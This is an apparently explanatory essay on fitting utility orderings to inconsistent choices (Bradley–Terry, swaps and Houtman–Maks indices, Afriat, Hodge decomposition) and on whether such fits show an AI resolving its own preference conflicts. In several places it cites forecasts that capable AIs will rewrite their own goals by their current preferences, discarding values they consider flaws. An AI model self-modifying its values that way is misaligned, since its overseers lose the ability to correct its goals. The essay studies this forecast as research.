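# Whether a utility function fitted to an agent's choices shows how the agent resolves its own inconsistent preferences

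## Two questions about inconsistent choices

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for the options an agent prefers. Economists and psychologists have long estimated such functions from people's choices, and AI researchers now do the same with language models, the systems behind chatbots. The choices often contradict one another, but the estimated function always ranks the options consistently, because any set of numbers has a single order.

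Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two of three options, A, B and C, and faces each pair equally often. It chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, but it chooses C over A 60% of the time, even though the first two results suggest it would choose A over C.

An analyst with this record can ask which single ranking summarizes it best. The answer is A, then B, then C, which matches more of the choices than any other ranking but gets the usual choice between A and C wrong. A ranking that an outside analyst estimates from an agent's recorded choices is a fitted ordering. The analyst can also ask what, if anything, the agent does about the conflict. A preference repair is a change inside the agent that removes an inconsistency among its own preferences. The analyst can compute a fitted ordering without knowing whether the agent has made any repair, which could happen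 with no analyst watching.

The difference matters for a forecast about capable AI. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect sufficiently capable AIs to notice conflicts among their own goals and resolve them by the preferences they have at the time. Coherence arguments supply a motive by claiming that agents whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, lose things they value and so have reason to satisfy those axioms. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts concluded in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) that there is some such pressure, but that it may be too weak to matter much. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted utility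 functions to the choices of 23 language models, found that the functions fitted larger models better, and concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven more recent models predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. How far these results support the forecast depends on whether repair of inconsistent preferences, or something like it, produced them.

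### Preferences, cycles and numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a rough working definition on which to prefer A to B is to take A to be more desirable or more worth choosing. On this definition, preference always compares two things. Theorists usually start from a weaker relation, "at least as good as", and ask whether an agent's comparisons satisfy two conditions.

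Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. Not everyone probably meets this requirement when comparing a world in which two more people learn to read with a world in which two more people live to sixty. But if a test forces the agent to choose, its choices will look complete even where it has no view on how the options compare.

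Transitivity requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Choices that violate transitivity, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, form a preference cycle. The agent with the 80, 80 and 60% shares has such a cycle if "prefers" means "chooses more than half the time". This definition is needed because the agent wavers on all three pairs, so the cycle is in its tendencies rather than in fixed choices.

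Over finitely many options, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive. When they are, one such function scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything Y is at least as good as, so X scores no lower than Y. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, X scores higher, because X's count includes X and Y's does not. For example, if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, their scores are 3, 2 and 1.

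The same recipe fails on the cycle. A is at least as good as itself and B, B as itself and C, and C as itself and A, so every option scores 2. Equal scores would mean the agent is indifferent among the three, but it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No other recipe would work, because the numbers would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no number is greater than itself. Any utility function an analyst reports for this agent is therefore only the best approximation to its preferences by some standard the analyst chose.

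Even when a utility function represents an agent's choices exactly, its numbers show only the order of the agent's preferences. Scores of 100, 7 and 0 would represent the same ranking as 3, 2 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes ordinal numbers like these as "just a convenient tool" that adds no information to the ranking itself. Measuring how much more an agent likes A than B requires further data, such as its choices among gambles.

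### Representing choices and causing them

The theorem also doesn't show what happens inside the agent. A utility function represents the agent's preferences if its numbers rank the options in the same order as the agent does, whether or not the agent uses anything like those numbers to choose.

Two examples in Rubinstein and Salant's *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) show how much the two can differ. In one, somebody receives the files of two job candidates in an alphabetical pile and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that the person prefers A to B, but the person never read the files and always takes the top one. With fifty candidates and every pair piled alphabetically, the choices would contain no cycles, and a utility function that ranks the candidates alphabetically would predict every choice. But the function has nothing to do with the candidates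 themselves, since turning each pile upside down would reverse the choices.

In the other example, a person has clear desires, which we can imagine measuring, but a mistake or an ill-suited rule of thumb leads the person to behave as if trying to satisfy them as little as possible. The choices are again consistent and a utility function fits them, but it ranks the options in the opposite order from the person's desires. Rubinstein and Salant therefore distinguish "behavioral" preferences, which describe choices, from "mental" ones, which are a person's attitudes toward the options.

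This doesn't mean that fitted functions usually mislead, since people often choose the option with the higher fitted utility because they want it more. But the function fits equally well when they choose it for another reason, so finding the cause of a choice takes evidence beyond the fit. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, report cycles in the pooled choices of language models but make no claim about the mechanism behind those choices. They say in a footnote that by "preferences" they mean only that the models behave as if preference orderings generated their choices.

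### What can happen to the agent

The three percentages do not settle why the agent chooses as it does, so here is one possible story. Suppose that A, B and C are cars and that a different feature stands out in each comparison, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory. The agent mostly notices speed when it compares A with B, safety when it compares B with C, and beauty when it compares C with A. Scores out of three might be these:

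| Car | Speed | Safety | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The agent usually chooses A over B because A is faster, B over C because B is safer, and C over A because C is better looking, so its choices form a cycle. Sometimes another feature catches its attention, more often in some pairs than in others, which is why the shares are 80, 80 and 60% rather than 100%.

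The agent may then change nothing, reverse a choice, discard a motive, or compromise between motives, while the analyst's ranking stays at A, B, C in every case.

Even an intelligent agent may do nothing about its inconsistent preferences. It may never compare the three choices together, or it may notice the cycle and not mind. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, argue that there is no reason to expect transitivity when a different feature matters in each comparison.

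The smallest change that would break the cycle is to reverse one choice, so that the agent chooses A over C, say 60% of the time, and its other choices stay the same. If the agent now judges A the better car, its preferences have changed and the conflict is gone. But if it still thinks C is better and has only formed a habit of taking A when C is the alternative, the conflict remains and the analyst can no longer see it.

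The agent might also stop caring about beauty. Its choice between A and C would then depend on speed or safety, and it would choose A as long as speed usually stands out. The agent would become consistent, but it would lose one of its values. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case of this sort for AI. A system that has an impulse of curiosity, but no fondness for that impulse, might replace it with an explicit calculation of what new information is worth. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* they add that an AI will fix what it considers a flaw, which may not be what anyone else considers a flaw.

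In a compromise, the agent keeps all three motives and gives each a fixed weight in every comparison. If speed counts double, the totals are 9 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C, and C's looks are no longer enough for it to beat A. In a simpler case from AI Impacts, a creature starts out indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones, and ends up treating a red ball as worth exactly twelve. Its preferences are mostly the same as before, but more consistent.

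Some ways of combining motives preserve the cycle. Suppose the agent lets the majority of features decide. A beats B on speed and beauty, B beats C on speed and safety, and C beats A on safety and beauty, so majority rule reproduces the agent's original cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences lists majority rule among five common ways of handling conflicting preferences. Another is reduction to a single scale, which is what giving speed double weight does. The entry also reports a 1986 proof by Steedman and Krause that no rule for combining partial rankings into an overall one can meet four plausible-looking conditions and always produce a complete and transitive ranking. An agent that tries to compromise must therefore give up at least one of these properties, and an outsider cannot deduce which from the fact that a conflict existed.

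An analyst who fits a new ranking after any of these four developments will get A, B, C again. If the agent did nothing, the ranking will match its choices as well as before. After a reversal, a discarded motive or a compromise, it will normally match them better. The analyst can't tell from the improvement alone which of those three occurred.

The agent could also have broken the cycle in other ways. Reversing its choice between A and B would have left the order B, C, A, and reversing its choice between B and C would have left C, A, B. The same entry on preferences gives the example of someone who ranks three brands of mustard A, B, C, then grows tired of A and now likes C better. To be consistent again, this person must reconsider where B belongs, and both C, A, B and C, B, A fit the change of taste. The fitted ordering contradicts the fewest of the agent's recorded choices. That makes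 it a sensible summary, but an agent repairing its preferences may care far more about one of the three comparisons than about the other two, and the percentages need not reflect that.

The fit can also improve without any change in the agent. An analyst who rarely asks the agent to choose between A and C will record fewer choices that conflict with the ranking A, B, C, so that ranking will fit the record better. Redescribing the options can have the same effect. The philosopher John Broome holds that if the context of a comparison affects how an agent perceives an option, the option's description should reflect this. On that view, "car A, judged for speed" and "car A, judged for beauty" might count as two options, and with enough such distinctions the cycle disappears. There may be good reasons to describe the choices that way, but the agent will still choose C over A 60% of the time.

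## How an analyst fits one ordering to choices that conflict

To fit an ordering, an analyst needs a record of the agent's choices and a way to measure how much an ordering disagrees with them. The analyst then chooses the ordering that disagrees least. Methods differ mainly in what they count as disagreement, and two reasonable methods can rank the same options differently.

An analyst can apply most of these methods by hand to the agent with the 80, 80 and 60% shares. Suppose the analyst has recorded 100 choices from each pair, and the agent chose A over B 80 times, B over C 80 times and C over A 60 times.

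### Discarding or reversing the fewest choices

The simplest approach is to throw out inconvenient choices until one ranking explains the rest. In 1985 the economists Houtman and Maks proposed measuring consistency by the largest share of the record that can survive this. He and Hu (2026), in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, write the index as

HM(D) = max |R| / |D|

where D is the whole record, R is any part of it that a single utility function can explain, and the bars count choices. An index of 1 means the analyst can keep everything.

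Three options have only six possible rankings, so we can check them all. The last column, which we use later, is for a record in which the analyst asked about C and A 1,000 times instead of 100.

| Ranking | Choices contradicted, out of 300 | Choices contradicted with C–A asked ten times as often, out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100 | 640 |
| A, C, B | 160 | 700 |
| B, A, C | 160 | 700 |
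| B, C, A | 140 | 500 |
| C, A, B | 140 | 500 |
| C, B, A | 200 | 560 |

When each pair is compared equally often, the ranking A, B, C fits best. It contradicts 20 choices between A and B, 20 between B and C, and 60 between A and C. It agrees with the other 200 of the 300 choices, so the index is 0.67. Checking every ranking soon becomes impractical as options are added, since ten options have more than 3.6 million rankings. As He and Hu note, computing the index is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large record.

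*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) introduced the swaps index, which also accounts for how bad each contradictory choice is. For each choice, the analyst counts the available options that a ranking places above the chosen one. The fitted ordering is the ranking with the lowest average count, and that average is the index. If a person picks the second-best of ten options, the count is one; if they pick the worst, it is nine. Houtman and Maks would discard one choice in either case. When every menu has just two options, at most one can rank above the choice, so the two methods agree. Our agent's swaps index is 100/300, or 0.33.

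Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that this ranking matches what the agent really prefers if, for every pair of options, the agent picks the better one more often than the worse one from the menus that contain both. Any wrong ranking has two neighbors in the wrong order. Exchanging them affects only the menus that contain both, and because the agent picks the better one more often there, the exchange lowers the total count. Repeating this leads to the true ranking. The condition holds for agents who occasionally pick an option by accident, and for agents who misjudge each option by a random amount. It can fail for agents who overlook options, because they may rarely choose a good option that they rarely notice. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) has a similar result for a chooser who deliberates only part of the time. Under a consistency condition, the swaps ranking matches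 the chooser's true preference.

The theorem does not apply to our agent, because no ranking could meet the condition for all three pairs. The method still returns the ranking A, B, C, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the agent holds it.

The swaps index also handles indifference poorly. If an agent is indifferent between options and tosses a coin, every ranking contradicts about half its choices, so it scores 0.5. Our agent scores 0.33 and looks more consistent, even though its choices contain a cycle. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, object that the index therefore counts the indifferent agent as the least rational possible, and add that it does not detect violations of transitivity in choice probabilities. The basic index gives agents better scores for being decisive as well as for being consistent, though Apesteguia and Ballester describe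 an extension that allows for ties.

### Budget choices and wasted money

When the choices are purchases, an analyst can also use prices to measure how far a choice departs from the fitted ordering. Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend. On Monday apples cost $1 and bananas $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 5 bananas. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and bananas $1, and the shopper buys 5 apples and 2 bananas. Each basket costs $12 on the day it is bought, when the other basket would have cost $9, so each day the shopper turns down the other basket with $3 to spare. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, no utility function explains both purchases.

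In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that some utility function explains a set of purchases exactly when it contains no contradictions of this kind, including ones that run through longer chains of purchases. An equivalent test is to look for a utility level u and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for every two purchases i and j

u(j) ≤ u(i) + λ(i) × (cost of basket j − cost of basket i, both at the prices of purchase i)

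If such numbers exist, the analyst can build a utility function from them. For the shopper, the cost difference is −$3 in both directions, so Monday's basket would need higher utility than Tuesday's, and Tuesday's higher than Monday's. No numbers can satisfy both requirements.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious such a failure is. The analyst shrinks every budget by the same proportion and ignores any rejected basket that the smaller budget could not have bought. Once the shopper's $12 shrinks to $9, neither basket costs less than the budget and the contradiction disappears, so the index is 9/12, or 0.75. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, describe the index as the proportion of wealth that the agent preserves despite the violations. They report that 57% of subjects in one laboratory experiment contradicted themselves at least once,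 but very few of the contradictions were severe by this measure.

Because the analyst uses one proportion for every budget, the contradiction that requires the largest adjustment determines the index, however rare it is. The economist Hal Varian's later version allows a different adjustment for each choice. Both versions need budgets that can shrink toward some natural point. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) applies revealed-preference methods to survey design. It has no single point of that kind, so it uses the Houtman–Maks index instead. Afriat's index does not apply to our agent's choices because they involve no prices.

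### Scores that predict percentages

A ranking can't express how often an agent wavers. The Bradley–Terry model does so by giving each option a score, u, and turning the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an option has a 50% chance of being chosen over one with an equal score, and a 73% chance if its score is 1 higher. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

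In the model, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C. Our agent chooses A over B at odds of 4 to 1, and B over C at the same odds. If the model were right, the agent would choose A over C at odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time, but it does so 40% of the time. No scores can match all three figures, so the analyst has to compromise.

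The usual compromise is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In this model, those are the scores for which each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A has 80 + 40 = 120 wins, B has 20 + 80 = 100, and C has 20 + 60 = 80.

Only differences between scores matter, so we can set B's score to 0. B won exactly half its comparisons, which fits if A is as far above it as C is below. Call that distance s, and write f(x) for 1/(1 + e^−x). A's expected wins must then satisfy

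100 × f(s) + 100 × f(2s) = 120

Trying s = 0.27 gives 56.7 + 63.2 = 119.9, which is close enough. The scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C, and the ranking is A, B, C.

Now suppose the analyst asks about C and A ten times as often. The agent still chooses C 60% of the time, so C beats A 600 times and A beats C 400 times. The totals become 480 wins for A, 100 for B and 620 for C. B still wins half its comparisons, but C now needs the positive score. Its expected wins must satisfy

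100 × f(s) + 1,000 × f(2s) = 620

The solution is s = 0.134, which gives 53.3 + 566.6 = 619.9. The scores are 0.13 for C, 0 for B and −0.13 for A, so the ranking is C, B, A.

| Choice | Agent | Model, pairs asked equally often | Model, C–A asked ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 57% | 47% |
| B over C | 80% | 57% | 47% |
| A over C | 40% | 63% | 43% |

The ranking is reversed, although the agent is the same in both cases. It switches when the analyst asks about C and A exactly three times as often as about the other pairs. At that point, every option wins half its comparisons, all three scores are 0, and the model represents the agent as indifferent.

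The second ranking (C, B, A) agrees with the agent's usual choice for only one pair, C and A. According to the earlier table, it contradicts 560 of the 1,200 choices, while B, C, A and C, A, B each contradict 500. An analyst who counted contradictions would therefore reject the ranking that Bradley–Terry produces from the same record.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large literature showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true scores when the choices follow the model. When they don't, it finds the scores that bring the model closest to the data, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes the result as a systematic pull toward the best transitive approximation. Which approximation is best depends on how often the analyst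 asked about each pair, because pairs with more data count for more. Unequal numbers are common in practice. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, chose each new pair for their language models adaptively, to learn as much as possible from a limited number of questions.

### What the scores leave out

When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores depend only on each option's total wins, and very different agents can have the same totals. A second agent might choose A over B 57% of the time, B over C 57% and A over C 63%. Its choices form no cycle, but its totals are 120, 100 and 80, the same as the first agent's, so it gets the same scores. In every hundred comparisons of each pair, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A about 23 fewer times each than the first agent does, so each option loses about 23 wins against one rival and gains as many against the other.

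A more extreme case is an agent that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time. Every option wins half its comparisons, so every score is 0. An agent that chooses by coin toss gets the same scores. An analyst who looked only at the scores would call both agents indifferent, although the first has a strong preference in every pair.

To tell such agents apart, the analyst has to compare the model's percentages with the observed ones. A standard measure is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the agent's actual choices. It is never positive, and values nearer zero are better. For one choice from each pair by our original agent, a model that assigns 50% to every option scores −2.08 on average. A model that uses the agent's true percentages scores −1.67, the best possible average. The fitted Bradley–Terry model scores −2.03, only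 about 13% of the way from the 50% model's score to the best possible one.

### Options with uncertain utility

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a related model in 1927. Each time the agent compares two options, it draws a utility for each from a bell curve and chooses the higher draw. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues used, each option has its own mean μ and its own variance σ², so that

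P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. The analyst again looks for the means and variances that make the recorded choices most probable.

Hamilton and colleagues note that this model and Bradley–Terry usually give very similar results when all the variances are equal. Letting the variances differ can change the results a lot. Suppose the means are 25 for A, 1.2 for B and 0 for C, and the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are 100 for A and 1 for each of the others. A's utility then varies so much that its higher mean has little effect on the predictions. The model predicts A over B 59% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 80%. Its log-likelihood for our agent is −1.85, which is about 56% of the way from coin-tossing to the best possible prediction, compared with 13% for Bradley–Terry.

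The ranking is still A, B, C, and the model still mispredicts the usual choice between A and C. The fit improved because the analyst switched to a more flexible model, not because the agent changed. Giving C the large variance instead, with suitable means, would fit equally well, so the large variance isn't a discovery about A.

### Splitting the record into a ranking and a remainder

The methods so far return an ordering, and the analyst has to work out separately how much it misses. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) split the comparisons into a part that comes from a ranking and a cyclic part, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and report both. They call the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking part.

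The method starts with a number for each pair, Y, which measures how strongly the agent favors one option over the other. One choice for Y is the logarithm of the odds. For our agent, that gives 1.39 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. The analyst then finds scores s that minimize the sum, over all pairs, of

w(i, j) × (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i, j))²

where the weight w is the number of comparisons for that pair.

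If the numbers came from a ranking with scores, they would cancel around the loop, because a walk from A to B to C and back to A must end at the score where it began. Ours add up to 3.18. Jiang and colleagues call this sum the curl, by analogy with the measure of rotation in a flowing liquid. With equal weights, each of the three pairs takes an equal share of it, 1.06. Subtracting that from each number leaves the part that a ranking can explain:

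| Comparison | Strength of preference | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| B over C | 1.39 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.65 | 1.06 |

The ranking part corresponds to scores of 0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the order is again A, B, C. But the squares of the numbers in the ranking column sum to 0.64 and those in the cyclic column to 3.37, so about 84% of the agent's squared strength of preference is cyclic. Jiang and colleagues say that when the remainder is this large, there may be no reasonable overall ranking. If C–A gets ten times the weight, the order reverses to C, B, A, as it did under Bradley–Terry.

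With more options, the remainder also shows where the inconsistency is. Some cycles involve only three options. Others run through longer loops and don't appear in any set of three, because the analyst never compared some pairs of options in the loop. Jiang and colleagues give the example of gourmets who agree that caviar, foie gras and truffles are better than hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, but disagree about the order within each group. A ranking of all six foods would then be reliable about which group is better, but not about the order within either group. Jiang and colleagues also warn against treating the remainder as error, since even one person who judges by several criteria can produce cycles.

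### Why the fitted ordering is always consistent

In the Bradley–Terry formula, A beats B more than half the time exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). The Thurstonian formula works the same way with means. Because Φ(0) is one half and the square root in the denominator is always positive, the variances can move a prediction closer to 50% or further from it, but never across it. Neither model can therefore predict a cycle, for the same reason that no utility function can represent one. Least-squares scores have the same limitation, and the two counting methods search only among rankings.

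An analyst who uses these methods therefore gets a consistent ordering, possibly with ties, from any agent, including one that chooses by rolling dice. Only the ordering's fit to the choices, not its consistency, can provide evidence about the agent.

A good fit is not guaranteed when there are many options. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n options form n(n−1)/2 pairs, each with its own percentage, while the model has only n−1 adjustable scores. With 500 options, 499 scores must fit 124,750 percentages. If the model matches nearly all of them, the agent's choices must lie close to the narrow set of patterns that scores can produce. A poor fit shows that they do not, but does not explain why. Chawla and colleagues, for instance, explain the misfit by a mixture of orderings, in which each choice follows one of several consistent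 rankings picked at random.

How good a fit looks also depends on the measure. Held-out accuracy is the share of choices not used in fitting that the model predicts correctly, when its prediction is always the option with the higher score. For our agent, with all pairs equally common, the accuracy is the average of 80, 80 and 40%, or 67%. The best possible predictions would get 73%, because the agent doesn't always choose the same option from a given pair. The model seems to do rather well by this measure, although by log-likelihood it barely improves on coin-tossing.

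Bradley–Terry reproduces the percentages of the second agent, which has the same scores but no cycle, almost exactly. Its held-out accuracy is still lower, at only 59%, because the agent chooses less consistently when offered the same pair. Accuracy can also rise when an agent becomes more decisive, even if its cycle remains. If the first agent began to choose A over B and B over C every time, but still chose C over A 60% of the time, accuracy would rise from 67% to 80%.

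### Tests that a random chooser would pass

Even a perfect fit is weak evidence of consistent preferences if the choices could hardly have conflicted. Suppose an analyst offers a shopper two budgets, and with the second the shopper can buy everything the first allows and more. The budget lines never cross, so no two purchases can contradict each other, and any shopper's choices will fit a single ordering.

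The economist Stephen Bronars addressed this problem in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (1987). He proposed simulating people who spend at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely. The power of the test is the share of these simulated people whose choices contradict each other. If the power is low, consistent choices are weak evidence that a person has consistent preferences, because people who spend at random would usually pass too.

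Andreoni and colleagues apply the method to two experiments. In the first, subjects divided money between themselves and a partner. Random choosers contradicted themselves in 75% of simulations, and real subjects in 9% of cases. In the second, subjects traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. Random choosers contradicted themselves in 91% of simulations, and real subjects in 44% of cases. Real subjects were clearly more consistent than random choosers in both experiments, but the raw efficiency scores need careful interpretation because random choosers can also score high. In the first experiment, their average efficiency was 0.88, and about two-fifths of them reached 0.95, a common threshold for acceptable consistency.

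Uniformly random spending may be the wrong comparison, because budget lines may cross in places where hardly anyone chooses. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also build artificial subjects by drawing each choice from those that real people made on the same budget. In an example with two budgets, Bronars' method gives a power of about 12%, while the new method gives 25% for one set of real choices on those budgets and zero for another. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, instead assume that a consumer chooses at random until the data show otherwise.

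The same idea applies to pairwise choices. If an agent tosses a coin once for each pair among A, B and C, two of the eight equally likely results are cycles, so it passes the test by avoiding a cycle 75% of the time. Our agent passes 60% of the time because it may depart from its usual choices in any one round. The test gets harder with more options, and a coin-tosser passes 38% of the time with four, 12% with five and 2% with six.

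Beating a coin-tosser's score shows only that an agent isn't choosing at random. The person in Rubinstein and Salant's example who always takes the top file would pass too. An agent with real conflicts can also easily pass a test that is hard for a coin-tosser. Suppose a diner always prefers caviar, foie gras and truffles to hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, but makes choices that form a cycle within each group. The best ranking matches all nine choices between the groups and two of the three within each group, for a total of 13 out of 15, or 87%. The figure is higher if the analyst asks mostly about pairs that cross the groups, but both cycles remain.

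## Whether a preference is anything more than a good fit

Distinguishing a fitted ordering from an agent's own preferences assumes that the agent has preferences beyond the pattern in its choices. Some economists and philosophers deny this and hold that a preference is just such a pattern. On their view, an agent whose choices fit an ordering better has more coherent preferences, and there is no further fact about whether it resolved its inconsistencies.

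### Preference as choice

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a strong version of this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (circulated in 2005, published in 2008). They write that "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous" (quoted in Moscati 2021, *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*). By their definition, a person prefers x to y if and only if the person would choose x over y when given the opportunity. This is a form of behaviorism, which treats preferences, beliefs and other mental states as only ways of redescribing behavior.

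Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reject the view and find three claims in it: economists should test theories only against choices, two theories with the same implications for choice have the same content, and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of some function. The second claim threatens the distinction most directly. The agent with the three cars could stop cycling because its judgment changed or merely because it formed a habit. If both led to the same choices from then on, Gul and Pesendorfer would see no difference between the two.

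Moscati reports an argument by the philosopher Johanna Thoma that behaviorism lets decision theorists avoid controversial commitments about psychological processes they know little about. Francesco Guala holds a related view, that a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways, given certain beliefs and circumstances. He argues that in a committee, a jellyfish or a robot, the mechanism behind the disposition isn't psychological, but we can still learn something by identifying the disposition.

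But Gul and Pesendorfer define preference by what the agent would choose, not by an analyst's summary, so their definition supports the fitted ordering less than one might expect. If "would choose" means "would usually choose", our agent prefers C to A, contrary to the ordering A, B, C. A behaviorist can say that the agent has become more coherent if its choices conflict less than before, but not if an analyst has merely found a better summary of the same choices. The view also doesn't allow inferences from choices to what happens inside the agent. In a passage about drug addicts quoted by Econlib (2006), Gul and Pesendorfer deny that consistent choices justify conclusions about brain functions. By their own standard, a good fit can't show that an agent noticed a conflict and resolved it.

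Critics doubt that choices can define preferences. Someone who takes the train may like trains better than buses, or may believe that the bus is running late. Moscati cites Dan Hausman, Richard Bradley and others for the point that different combinations of preference and belief can lead to the same choice, so the choice alone doesn't reveal the preference. Some economic models, including Gul and Pesendorfer's own model of temptation, also use preferences between situations that the person could never choose between. Schipper (2010) argues similarly in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

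### Preference as a predictive pattern

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds a milder view, that beliefs and desires are real because they are patterns that let us predict behavior. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates the idea with pictures of 900 dots, in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones and random errors obscure the pattern to varying degrees. One could transmit a picture by listing every dot (the "bit map"), but if there are few errors, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes less information. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description. Philosophers often call such views interpretivism, because they tie having a preference to what an interpreter could predict by attributing it.

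We can apply the test to our agent's 300 choices, 100 from each pair. If the receiver already knows which pair the agent faced each time, listing the choices takes 300 bits, one for each. The sender can instead name the ranking A, B, C, give the number of exceptions, and identify which 100 of the 300 choices they are. This takes about 282 bits, so the ranking is a real pattern by Dennett's standard. But the sender could also name the cycle, A over B, B over C and C over A, which has only 80 exceptions and takes about 258 bits, so it is also a real pattern and a better one. A good fit to a consistent ordering therefore doesn't make an agent's preferences consistent, even for an interpretivist.

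Dennett allows that the same data can contain rival patterns. He imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer, and both can get rich. Dennett argues that two such observers interpreting a person's beliefs and desires may disagree about particular actions and each win some of the bets. There may be no deeper fact that settles which interpretation is right.

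That conclusion holds only if neither observer can improve by studying where the other wins, which isn't the case for our agent. An observer who bets on the ranking and one who bets on the cycle disagree only about A and C. Betting on the cycle wins 60% of the time there, so the observer who uses the ranking can see exactly what to correct. Two interpretations could be much harder to separate when there are many options and several overlapping conflicts.

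Dennett also shows that different processes can produce nearly the same pattern. He made one set of striped pictures by printing clean stripes and adding errors. He made another by starting with blurred stripes and sharpening them, repeatedly recoloring small groups of neighboring dots to match the majority color in each group. A careful observer can tell the two sets apart, because the sharpened stripes more often have edges slightly out of place. Dennett says it can still be rational to ignore the difference and use the simplest description. That makes sense if the goal is only to predict the stripes, but not if it is to learn whether a picture started with clean stripes or was sharpened from blurred ones.

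### Preferences as causes of choice

Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states that help explain choices. They compare these states to electrons, which physicists accept as real because their best theories require them. The best theories of economic decisions require preferences, they argue, so economists should treat preferences as real unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. An economist could use only choices as evidence and still have a theory about the preferences that cause them, just as archaeologists study broken pots to learn how people lived.

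A record of choices may leave out the agent's reasons, as an example from Amartya Sen shows. A dinner guest would take the largest apple at home, but when offered a large, a medium and a small apple, takes the medium one. When offered only the medium and small apples, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone explains both choices. The guest may be following a norm of politeness, seeking approval, or ranking combinations of apple and situation. Dietrich and List point out that these explanations can fit the same past choices but imply different answers to the question "why did you do that?" and different choices in new situations.

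Moscati objects that Dietrich and List declare preferences real by fiat. They appeal to our best theories without specifying which theories are best, and some respectable theories explain decisions by rules of thumb and don't mention preferences. The objection matters for fitted orderings because a rule of thumb can produce choices that an ordering fits well. Even someone who accepts that preferences are real needs a reason to think that a fitted ordering describes the agent's preferences.

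On the mentalistic reading of decision theory, utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, while on the behavioristic reading they only represent the agent's preferences. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic reading is preferable for describing agents, but that the behavioristic one is indispensable for saying how they should choose. The forecast that capable AIs will resolve conflicts among their preferences draws on both uses of the theory. Coherence arguments are about how an agent has reason to choose, whereas the forecast describes what agents will do and why. Showing that an agent's choices satisfy the axioms doesn't show that the agent made them consistent for the reasons those arguments give.

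### One set of preferences, several possible processes

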